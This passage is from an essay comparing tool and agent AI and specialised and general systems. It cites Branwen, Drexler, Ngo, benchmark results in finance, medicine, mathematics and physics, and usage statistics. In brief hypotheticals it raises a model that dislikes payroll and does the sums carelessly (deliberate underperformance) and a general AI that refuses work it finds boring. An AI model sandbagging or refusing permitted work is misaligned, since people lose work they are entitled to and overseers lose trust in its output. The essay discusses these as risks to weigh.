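The writer Gwern Branwen thought that people would abandon even safe tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents have advantages in both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Here *h* is the share of the time that a person takes, and *s* is how many times faster the software becomes. Suppose an expense claim takes ten minutes, eight for the software and two for a manager's approval, so *h* is 0.2. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster, and no improvement to the software can make it more than 5 times faster. If the manager's approval were also removed, the process would be 125 times faster than it was originally.

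People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. He also writes that we want to reach our destination without having to drive, not to be given excellent directions.

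These pressures are strongest where speed matters. A company that pays expenses once a month loses almost nothing by having a manager spend two minutes on each claim, and doing so may prevent fraud. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but expects the pressures to persist.

Branwen's second argument is that choosing what to compute, and which data to learn from, is a kind of action. Suppose a company rejects any expense above some limit between £1 and £1,024, and a program has to discover the limit from ten rulings. If the program can choose the amounts, it can halve the remaining range each time and find the exact limit, whereas rulings on ten random amounts will typically leave a range of about £170. Branwen gives many other cases, such as medical trials that stop as soon as the answer is clear and neural networks that concentrate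 on the relevant parts of an image. He adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

This argument uses the word "action" very broadly. A network that gives more weight to one part of an image than another makes a choice in Branwen's sense, but this gives it no opportunity to refuse its work or spend money. Developers can therefore get many of the gains he describes without giving a system any freedom that would worry Karnofsky. A program that picks which expense amounts to ask about is a borderline but harmless case.

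Later events supported the economic argument much more clearly than the argument about intelligence. Developers connected their models to browsers and computers, and customers wanted the results. But the models acquired most of their general knowledge in pre-training, before they had acted on anything. Branwen had written that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits the present sequence of pre-training followed by reinforcement learning rather well. He was struck that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Karnofsky was further off when he told Tallinn that people would probably need to understand general intelligence before they could build it.

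### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needed a single general system and proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, with bounded time and resources. Research and development also consist of tasks, so AI can automate them too, and one of the services is developing new services. In this model, agents are products that people order for particular jobs.

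Take the company with forty new employees abroad. A system of services might handle the manager's request as follows.

1. An intake service turns her email into a task: pay these people correctly on the last working day of each month.
2. A planning service looks for existing services that could help. It finds some for translation, tax law and bank transfers, but no payroll calculator for that country.
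3. A development service builds a calculator from the translated tax rules.
4. A testing service runs it on the 480 payslips that the foreign firm issued last year and finds six that differ.
5. An accountant looks at the six and sees that the calculator has missed an allowance for new parents. The development service corrects it, and the testing service runs the payslips again.
6. The manager approves the first month's total, and a payment service transfers the money.

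From the second month, only the calculator and the payment service have to run. No part of the system is assigned to make the company succeed or has spare computing time for unrelated problems, such as those about prime numbers.

This strengthens the case for step 4, that narrow systems can answer the questions people want answered, because new programs can be built as the company's needs change. But whatever builds them must be able to handle any domain that comes next. Drexler accepts this. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" in his model plays the role of "general" in artificial general intelligence, and his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, equate automated service development with general intelligence. So his proposal has no single general agent, but the collection of services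 as a whole is a general system.

Drexler also argues that a translation service can benefit from broad knowledge of the world and still do nothing but translate. A model trained on texts about cooking, law and football would translate a contract for a footballer's restaurant better than one trained only on grammar. On this view, limiting a service's task keeps it safe, however broad its knowledge is.

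### Whether separate parts can compete

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, accepted that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman general agent. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

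Some work is hard to split between separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass such an impression to a service for writing essays. He objected to links between modules that were simple enough for people to specify, because learned links had generally worked better. He would accept a mind made of modules as long as training could shape both the modules and the links. The payroll request fits Drexler's proposal partly because a payslip is either right or wrong and stays the same as it passes from one service to the next.

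Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities. A translator, a tax adviser and a programmer all have to understand written instructions, so it may be cheaper to build one system that understands them and can learn new jobs quickly. The service that assigns work to the others would also need to understand the world broadly and make plans that run for months, so it would closely resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

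Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, also thought that unified agents seemed to work better. Drexler wrote to him that this common intuition rests on an illusion of simplicity. A single agent looks efficient because people don't ask what is inside it, but it would need all the same abilities as the separate services, plus something to coordinate them. He argues in the report that combining them in one agent also makes the goals harder to get right, since one set of goals must then motivate every useful task. A commenter on Shah's summary was not convinced and raised a version of Tallinn's main loop with services in place of the tool, asking why somebody couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet.

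Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about competition. Ngo argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep her, and it may end up with a system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value without limit. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it a more relevant threat than the others Ngo had in mind. But he saw little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions. He thought people could guide and monitor AI development from outside the fast part of the process, and that their oversight would often be worth the resources it took. The manager in the payroll example spends only a few minutes a month on approval, so a rival that skipped this step seems unlikely to ruin the company.

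OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. Large language models have since settled part of the dispute in Ngo's favour, because a single pre-trained model can now translate the tax rules, write the calculator and test it. Ngo had expected unified systems without separate modules, and he repeated this in a correction quoted in *Open Thread 208* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) wrote that the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated" but that his abstract model still fitted quite well.

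Both can be right, because a company can give one model several bounded jobs. But doing so loses some of the safety that Drexler expected from separate services. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule about new parents. If the calculator and the test come from systems that err independently, both will misread it in about one case in 400. If both come from the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the error will get past the test in one case in 20. The old payslips caught the error here only because people had prepared them.

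### The claim that minds are already plentiful

In 2019 a blogger on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, made a blunter case against general AI. The blogger argued that specialised computation is worth buying, but not another human-like mind, because the world already has 7.7 billion general intelligences, many of them available for less than $2 an hour, and nobody complains of a shortage. On this view, science is held back by the supply of data, equipment and experiments. Doctors can check the results of a program that detects cancer, but a program trying to learn how to cure it couldn't go back and give the same patient a different drug. Simulation was little help, since simulating even one gene for a few nanoseconds took a supercomputer. A follow-up essay described an imagined machine that was brilliant but still had to wait for the next shipment of niobium.

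Readers replied that artificial minds need not resemble another billion people. They could be faster, cheaper, better at working together, or more intelligent than anyone alive, and even a machine of ordinary intelligence could do a great deal with existing knowledge. One reader added that a cleverer machine might find a quicker source of niobium. Another objection was that waiting for experiments would also limit narrow AI, which the blogger expected to bring tremendous progress.

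That last reply is hard to answer. Experiments are scarce, but that favours narrow systems only if they need fewer experiments for the same result. Some problems also need no equipment beyond a computer. The Riemann hypothesis was one, and it remained unproved despite the world's many capable people. In the office, the people who could help are mostly somewhere else. Somebody on the other side of the world might repair the spreadsheet for $2, but finding that person and explaining the problem would take longer than the repair.

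### Scoring the predictions

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a forum post assessed the predictions about tools and agents. It credited Karnofsky with anticipating systems that produce answers for people to use, but judged that Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were quickly turning those systems into agents. Commenters were divided. One was surprised that so much general ability hadn't required agency, and was tempted to call the result a draw. Another remarked that ChatGPT usually understood what people meant, and that a robot running on a similar model would probably fill a cauldron without flooding the room. Yudkowsky's colleagues had used that task to illustrate how a simple goal could go wrong.

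The case for Branwen's view is stronger now that models routinely work as agents. The code that makes them agents often resembles Tallinn's main loop, but it also shows the model the result of each action. Karnofsky's narrower claim, that a general system need not be an agent, has also held up, since ChatGPT began as a general system that only replied, but he misjudged how tempting reasonable people would find it to build agents.

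The loop can still keep Karnofsky's separation between calculating an action and carrying it out, because whoever writes the code can make it wait for approval at any point. A company could let an agent prepare all forty payslips on its own and stop it before the bank transfer. But Karnofsky also believed that a tool would have no wants, and a pause before the transfer doesn't guarantee that. If training had left the model with a distaste for payroll, it could still do the sums carelessly.

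## 2020–2026: Specialised and general systems compared on the same work

Even if a general system doesn't refuse to do payroll, it is a poor choice if a narrow system does it better or much more cheaply. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues made the best recent case for specialised systems in a February 2026 paper. Their slogan is that no single AI should fold both proteins and laundry.

### Finite resources and conflicting tasks

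The paper argues that because energy and computing power are limited, whatever a system uses for one task is unavailable for the others. If it tried to learn infinitely many tasks, the amount available for each would approach zero. The paper also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, but a single learner could suit all the problems people care about without contradicting that theorem.

The argument from resources works for tasks that have nothing in common. Suppose instead that ten office jobs each take 10 units of training, 8 of which go to skills that every job needs, such as reading instructions and doing arithmetic. Ten specialists would need 100 units. A general system would need 8 for the shared skills and 2 for each job, or 28 in total. If it were also given 100 units, the other 72 could go to improving it at all ten jobs.

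Goldfeder and colleagues also warn of negative transfer, in which learning one task harms another. For example, a model with one adjustable number might need it to be 1 for tax letters and 3 for wedding invitations. If developers train it on both, it settles on 2 and is off by 1 every time, whereas two separate models would get both right. A larger model can avoid the compromise by storing both numbers and learning when to use each. Many large language models do something similar, using a router to send each piece of text to a few of their groups of weights, called experts. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as a concession that even general systems do best by specialising internally.

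The evidence on this is mixed. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five such models used for subjects including medicine, law and code. They scored how isolated each subject was, with 1 meaning that the subject shared no experts with the others. Medicine scored 0.58 in one of Alibaba's Qwen models but only 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1, so a capable model can also share most of its experts between subjects. In either case, the office worker uses one system for both her tax letter and her invitations.

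Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. Its second version entered a blind contest in 2020, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. According to Jumper and colleagues (2021), its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best entry. But its rivals were specialised programs too, so the contest did not test whether a general system would do worse. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that it would, unless it developed the same specialisation internally. That exception undermines much of their argument, because a general system that did so would be able to predict protein structures as well as do unrelated work such as folding laundry.

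### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires a new skill. Such a system would be general in the usual sense, though they reject the word because no learner can master everything. It would turn itself into specialists, or assemble them, as needed, and Drexler's services would have worked in much the same way. A company that wants only a fixed payroll program would gain little from such a system, because most of its value lies in how fast it would learn the next job.

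Their real disagreement with other AI companies is about how to build such a learner. They favour a variety of models, including "world models" that simulate how a situation will develop, and they doubt that systems which write one piece of text after another will be enough. If each piece has the same chance *e* of being wrong, then the chance that *n* pieces are all right is

P = (1 − *e*)^*n*

which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. For the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, with an error in one line per million and no corrections, the chance of getting every line right would have been about one in 24 million. The formula is correct, but it assumes that nobody goes back to fix anything. A proof-checker finds the bad lines and the model can try again.

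### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. Slightly more than half of its training text came from finance. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57, but a narrower and much older kind of statistical program scored 83 after training on similar documents.

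Later that year, a general model also overtook a specialised one in medicine. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was tuned on medical material, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while GPT-4 scored about 82 with a simple prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 without changing the model. Its method, Medprompt, looks up similar questions, shows GPT-4 the reasoning it wrote for them earlier, and asks the new question five times with the answer options in a different order, none of which is specific to medicine. But a hospital that simply typed its questions into GPT-4, without Medprompt, would have done better with Med-PaLM 2.

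### Starting from the same model

GPT-4 was probably much larger than either specialist, and size alone makes a large difference. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) tested several general models on 300 astronomy questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights scored 0.39, and an older Gemma with 4 billion weights scored 0.10. So a small astronomy specialist that lost to GPT-5.5 might have lost because of its size.

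The same problem affects *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests whether models can reason from visual evidence in real experiments. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent, against 37.3 per cent for 24 general models. Size can't fully explain the gap, because one specialised model with 397 billion weights scored only 29.0 per cent, though it still beat several mid-range general models.

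A fairer test compares a general model with a copy of it trained for the domain. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a medical version of it, UltraMedical. The medical version did worse than the original on both tests of medical jargon, and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The researchers examined the two models' internals and found that medical training had made the model rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, but had not reorganised what it knew.

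In materials science, by contrast, specialised training raised a Qwen model's score on the hard research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026) from 36.7 per cent to 55.4, the highest of any model. OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 48.9 to 58.4), so the specialist's lead was well within the margin of error. The specialist has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so it should be cheap to run. It also shares the test's name, which suggests that one team made both and knew what kind of problem to prepare it for. Even so, a gain of almost 19 points from the same starting model is the best evidence here that specialising can work.

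Both results come from models that had extensive general training before specialisation. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) examines when in training developers should split one shared model into separate models for different domains. Among models with 2.7 billion weights, splitting into 64 domains gave the best performance regardless of when the split came. After a long period of shared training, though, the most specialised models seemed to need only a few more training steps. The researchers preferred 16 domains in practice, because it is expensive to maintain 64 models and send each request to the right one. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues on the value of specialising, but most of the learning still came from general training.

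A system can also specialise in a form of answer instead of a subject. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a model built for making decisions, with leading general models on 13 tests, most of them multiple-choice. Jev came first on two and last on four. Its worst result was on mathematical word problems, where it scored 75 and the typical general model scored 92.7, probably because these problems require working out the answer before choosing it.

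### Weather and protein structure

Specialised systems have a much stronger record in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of global weather data. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the company's later model for tropical storms predicted their paths better than the leading conventional models did.

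These comparisons were with conventional weather models, not with Claude or ChatGPT. A chat model would have difficulty competing because GraphCast starts from measurements at more than a million points around the globe, and very little of that information appears in written text. A general agent could download and run GraphCast, but the forecast would still come from GraphCast.

General systems can already operate specialised protein-design software. In Anthropic's own tests, its Mythos 5 model, using such software without human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing candidate drugs. It chose where on the target a drug should attach, selected and ran the programs, and recovered when they failed. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets. The specialised software was still necessary, but the general model did the work of the scientist who would otherwise have operated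 it.

Mythos-class models have also outperformed models trained specifically on protein sequences at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished data from a gene-therapy company, and the Mythos-class models had no special training for it and relied on reasoning about biology. The result shows that a specialised model's lead in one part of a science does not necessarily extend to a neighbouring part. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of a virus to predict, so the result does not establish that a general model can replace AlphaFold.

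### Mathematics

In 2024, specialised systems still seemed to be the best AI systems at mathematics. Google DeepMind tested two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems then took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

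A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 with general reasoning models, which read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the seven extra points are only a rough measure of progress. Google's model, a version of Gemini, was still a general model, but Google had given it extra mathematical training and some general hints.

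Since then, AI systems have moved from school problems to research. djbinder (2026) judges in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the leading systems have recently become superhuman at solving open problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced results from an "internal frontier model" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that the model tried, in *On mass-produced math*. The model solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27 per cent.

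The evidence suggests that the model is general, perhaps with a great deal of mathematical training. "Frontier model" is the industry's usual name for its most capable general models. OpenAI also measures the computing used in hours of ChatGPT Pro, plans to release the model to scientists, and intends to keep testing its internal models on other sciences. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the model had been trained only for proofs, its results would instead support the case for specialised systems.

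The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, has a similar history. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with proving that they can. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of trying the same model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents reached the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 translating it into Lean. Astra is a general system, since OpenAI sells it for all kinds of work. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already spent almost a year on the problem with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which are also general products.

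OpenAI's October release covered a far wider range of problems than any specialised mathematical system had. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists results on randomness in computing, quantum circuits, the physics of two-dimensional materials and faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A specialised system, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, had worked on matrix multiplication in 2022. It treated the search for faster methods as a game, and found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, for a kind of arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The 2026 result applies to matrices of any size. Earlier methods needed time proportional to about *n*^2.37 for an *n*-by-*n* matrix, so doubling *n* multiplied the work by 5.2. The new exponent is 9/4, which reduces that factor to 4.8. AlphaTensor was good at lowering a score that its designers had chosen,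 while the 2026 result, according to Aaronson, took a completely different approach from its predecessors.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature, but wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart". A program limited to one of those fields would have had no basis for trying it.

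OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to depend on one company's secret method either. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both released proofs of Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture on the same day in November 2026. The conjecture is that the permanent of a matrix cannot be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, a very similar calculation, can.

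### Physics

In physics, the evidence is clearer about what kind of system did the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right area could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They tested five general models in ordinary consumer software, without tools designed for physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, each solved 46.

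One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black hole in a four-dimensional model. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to recognise the connection, adapt the equations to four dimensions, and write a program to solve them numerically. Two of the weaker models found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. They had the right specialist knowledge but had not understood how the problem differed from the one in the paper.

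Astra failed only one problem, which required guessing the equation behind a given curve. The researchers initially marked several of its other answers wrong, until the experts who had set those problems found errors in their own solutions. The test didn't include a specialised physics system, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better, but such a system could have solved at most one more problem than Astra.

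Chandra and colleagues still think that people need to choose the problems. In their experience, agents asked for new problems focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. They had no measurements of this, and it differs from step 2 of the argument, which predicts that our questions will bore the machine.

### Which work suits which system

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both have large collections of past cases in a standard format. Their answers always take the same form, and anyone can score them against the observed weather or laboratory findings. Developers can therefore design a specialised system entirely around turning one kind of input into one kind of output. Domestic payroll is similar, and few companies would gain much accuracy by replacing a working payroll program with Claude.

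However, a clear score alone does not give specialists the advantage. Mathematics has the clearest score, because a proof-checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, yet general models now do better there than the specialists of 2024. Developers can use the checker to train a general model just as they can a narrow one. Unlike in weather forecasting, the solver doesn't know in advance which ideas it will need. The office worker with a column that doesn't add up has a smaller version of this problem. She needs a system that can consider every likely cause, which might be a formula, a currency, a duplicated receipt or a letter O that a colleague typed instead of a zero.

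The pattern has exceptions in both directions. A specialised model matched the best general one on difficult materials research, and general models beat the specialised protein models at predicting viral shells. The pattern also reflects only what developers have built so far. Nobody has spent as much on a specialised contract law model as OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on general models, so we don't know how good one could be.

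### What specialists save

A specialised model can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a general one, because it may be cheaper. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, argue this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They note that agents spend much of their time on repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or turning a request into a command. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They examined three existing agent systems and judged that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the requests. Their method is to record what the large model does, group similar requests, and train a small model for each group, while the large model still handles the rest.

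Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 requests a day at a penny each, which costs £10. If a small model handles 600 of them at a twentieth of the price, the bill falls to £4.30. But if the small model makes one more mistake per 100 requests, and each takes £1 of staff time to correct, the extra mistakes cost £6, which is more than the £5.70 saved. Small models therefore make most sense for jobs they do almost perfectly, or where mistakes cost little.

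The physics test shows that a model's price can be misleading. The table gives the results with web access. Providers charge for each token, which is a piece of text that a model reads or writes.

| Model | Correct out of 50 | Tokens, in millions | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 49 | 37 | $116 | $2.37 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 46 | 211 | $240 | $5.23 |
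| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 34 | 607 | $95 | $2.79 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 27 | 1,026 | $37 | $1.39 |
| **GLM 5.3** | 21 | 972 | $312 | $14.84 |

DeepSeek's tokens cost on average about an eighty-fifth as much as Astra's, but it used 27 times as many and got fewer answers right, so each correct answer was only about 40 per cent cheaper. The user would also have to find out which 27 of its 50 answers were correct. The table shows that the price of a request is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. It doesn't refute the NVIDIA paper, because all five models are general, and filling in forms with a small model doesn't require such long reasoning.

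General models can also cost less than the people who would otherwise do the work. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each on average, excluding the cost of the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each complete solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

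### General systems that build narrow ones

In June 2026 Anthropic described a project that is hard to place on either side of the comparison, because a general system, Mythos 5, built a specialised one. Mythos 5 worked on genomics research for more than a week with little human direction. It gathered data on millions of individual cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. The new model outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was a hundred times smaller.

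The finished model is about as narrow as AlphaFold, and a biologist can use it without using Mythos 5. For matching cells, step 4 is true and a narrow system is enough. But a general system decided which data to collect and what kind of model to train. Teams of human specialists did that work for AlphaFold. *Response to Blake Richards* had predicted this division of labour, arguing that a sufficiently general system would invent AlphaFold if it needed to.

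The materials specialist in *FrontierMat* also began as a general model, and the small models that the NVIDIA paper recommends would learn from a large model's records. If general systems become the cheapest way to make narrow ones, there should be many more narrow systems than now, including some for jobs too small to justify a team of engineers. The company with forty employees abroad could have a general system write and test its payroll program, then run the program every month for almost nothing.

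That would suit people who worry that a general system would lose interest, because its work would end once the program passed its tests. It would also make step 5 harder to defend as a claim about what people need. The payroll program needs no general system in an ordinary month, but when the foreign government changes its tax law, somebody or something has to read the new law and rewrite the program.

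## 2023–2026: What people ask AI systems for

AI companies now publish statistics on what people ask for, which help show how often people need something as open-ended as help with a new tax law. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and classified one message from each. By the end of that period, about 29 per cent of messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, while writing and looking up information each made up about 24 per cent. Computer programming made up only 4.2 per cent over the whole period.

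### How a model sorts conversations that nobody reads

Nobody on the research team saw the messages. Each one went through the following steps.

1. A program removes names and other personal details.
2. A small language model reads the message together with up to ten earlier ones. It needs them because a message such as "10 more" makes sense only if the user has just asked for, say, activities to do with teenagers.
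3. Following written instructions, the model picks one of 24 labels, such as "translation" or "cooking and recipes".
4. The researchers receive the labels and count them.

To check the model's labels, the team had people classify some conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. The human labels mostly matched the model's.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. A model summarises each conversation, and the system then discards the text. Software groups similar summaries and matches each group to official lists of work tasks and household activities. It removes any group with fewer than ten users to protect privacy, so the published data omit the rarest requests and make people's requests look less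 varied than they are.

The companies also choose the categories. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers instead asked 52 people to run their own chat histories through a labelling tool and share only the labels, which covered 140,834 messages. They warn that stigma about using AI discourages people from sharing their conversations, so volunteers may not be typical.

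### The shares since 2023

Writing often made up a third to a half of each month's conversations in the Australian part of WildChat in 2023 and early 2024, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). In OpenAI's newest figures, which cover a million consumer requests a month, writing's share fell from 34% in July 2024 to 21% in the latest month (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

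| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Practical guidance** | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| **Writing** | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| **Programming, maths and data analysis** | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| **Images and other media** | 2.0% | 8.8% |

About one message in five now seeks information, roughly as many as ask for writing, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data*.

People still use AI to write code. The figures that show a fall in programming leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Decoder reported that coding was still the largest use of Claude in February 2026, at 35 per cent. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counted what Claude produced in chats and in Cowork, its agent for office work, but not in its separate coding product. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by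 documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

What people ask for depends just as much on the setting. Iscenko and colleagues found that 86.5 per cent of conversations in Google's consumer products had nothing to do with paid work. Leisure accounted for 26.4 per cent of all conversations and education for 20.7 per cent. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's assistant for businesses, only a little over 2 per cent of prompts were for chat or entertainment, while almost 60 per cent were requests for information or for improvements to existing content. Outside the industry, *compar:IA* (2026) covers over 175,000 conversations from a French government service that lets people compare chatbots. Users mostly wanted to learn something, get advice, produce content or find information.

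### Are these requests dull?

Many requests to AI systems look routine. Three reviewers read 148 queries for *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026) and judged that 43.2 per cent did not need an AI system. Of the 75 queries for information, 76 per cent were for a simple fact. The sample is small, but the larger studies also contain many routine requests. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT writing requests in Chatterji and colleagues' sample were to edit, translate or summarise text that the user had supplied. Claude's users ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at six in the evening as on average.

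Other requests need judgement. Iscenko and colleagues found that "non-routine cognitive" tasks, which call for problem-solving or creativity rather than following fixed rules, make up almost 65 per cent of work-related requests to Gemini, compared with 35 per cent of the tasks in the official US list of what workers do. However, the most over-represented of these tasks were ones that need little expertise, such as rewriting news reports in another language. Help with decisions is the most common request from Americans who use ChatGPT at work, at 21.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Prompts that ask Claude for an academic paper typically take more than 16 years of education to understand.

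The most demanding requests are rare but increasing. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues measured the share of Codex users with individual accounts who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That share rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, though it may have started very small.

Percentages also don't show how many such requests there are. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If one in 100,000 posed a problem that would interest a researcher, there would be about 26,000 such messages a day. The open problems that general systems solved in 2026 would not show up in any of the shares above.

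The topic of a request doesn't show whether a model finds it dull. There is more evidence about what bores people. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. So people hand over some tasks because they find them dull. That makes step 2 more plausible if a general mind is bored by the same things as an accountant, but the accountant would find a machine that never gets bored with receipts very useful.

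### Questions people don't ask

Usage records contain only what people ask of the systems they already have. The share of requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation abilities. It later fell but stayed well above its old level. People had presumably wanted pictures before then, but few made requests they expected to fail.

People must also have had harder questions before chatbots could take them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American freelancer whose doctors had misdiagnosed them for over nine years, until Claude pieced their medical history together. The freelancer surely wanted an answer during the years when no chatbot could have taken the question, which were most of the nine.

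Scientists' requests may also differ from their priorities. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and found that data analysis was the main use of Claude, at 33.7 per cent of sessions, according to *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* in EconoTimes. Yet scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results. They may not trust Claude's ideas, or they may enjoy coming up with their own, but session counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

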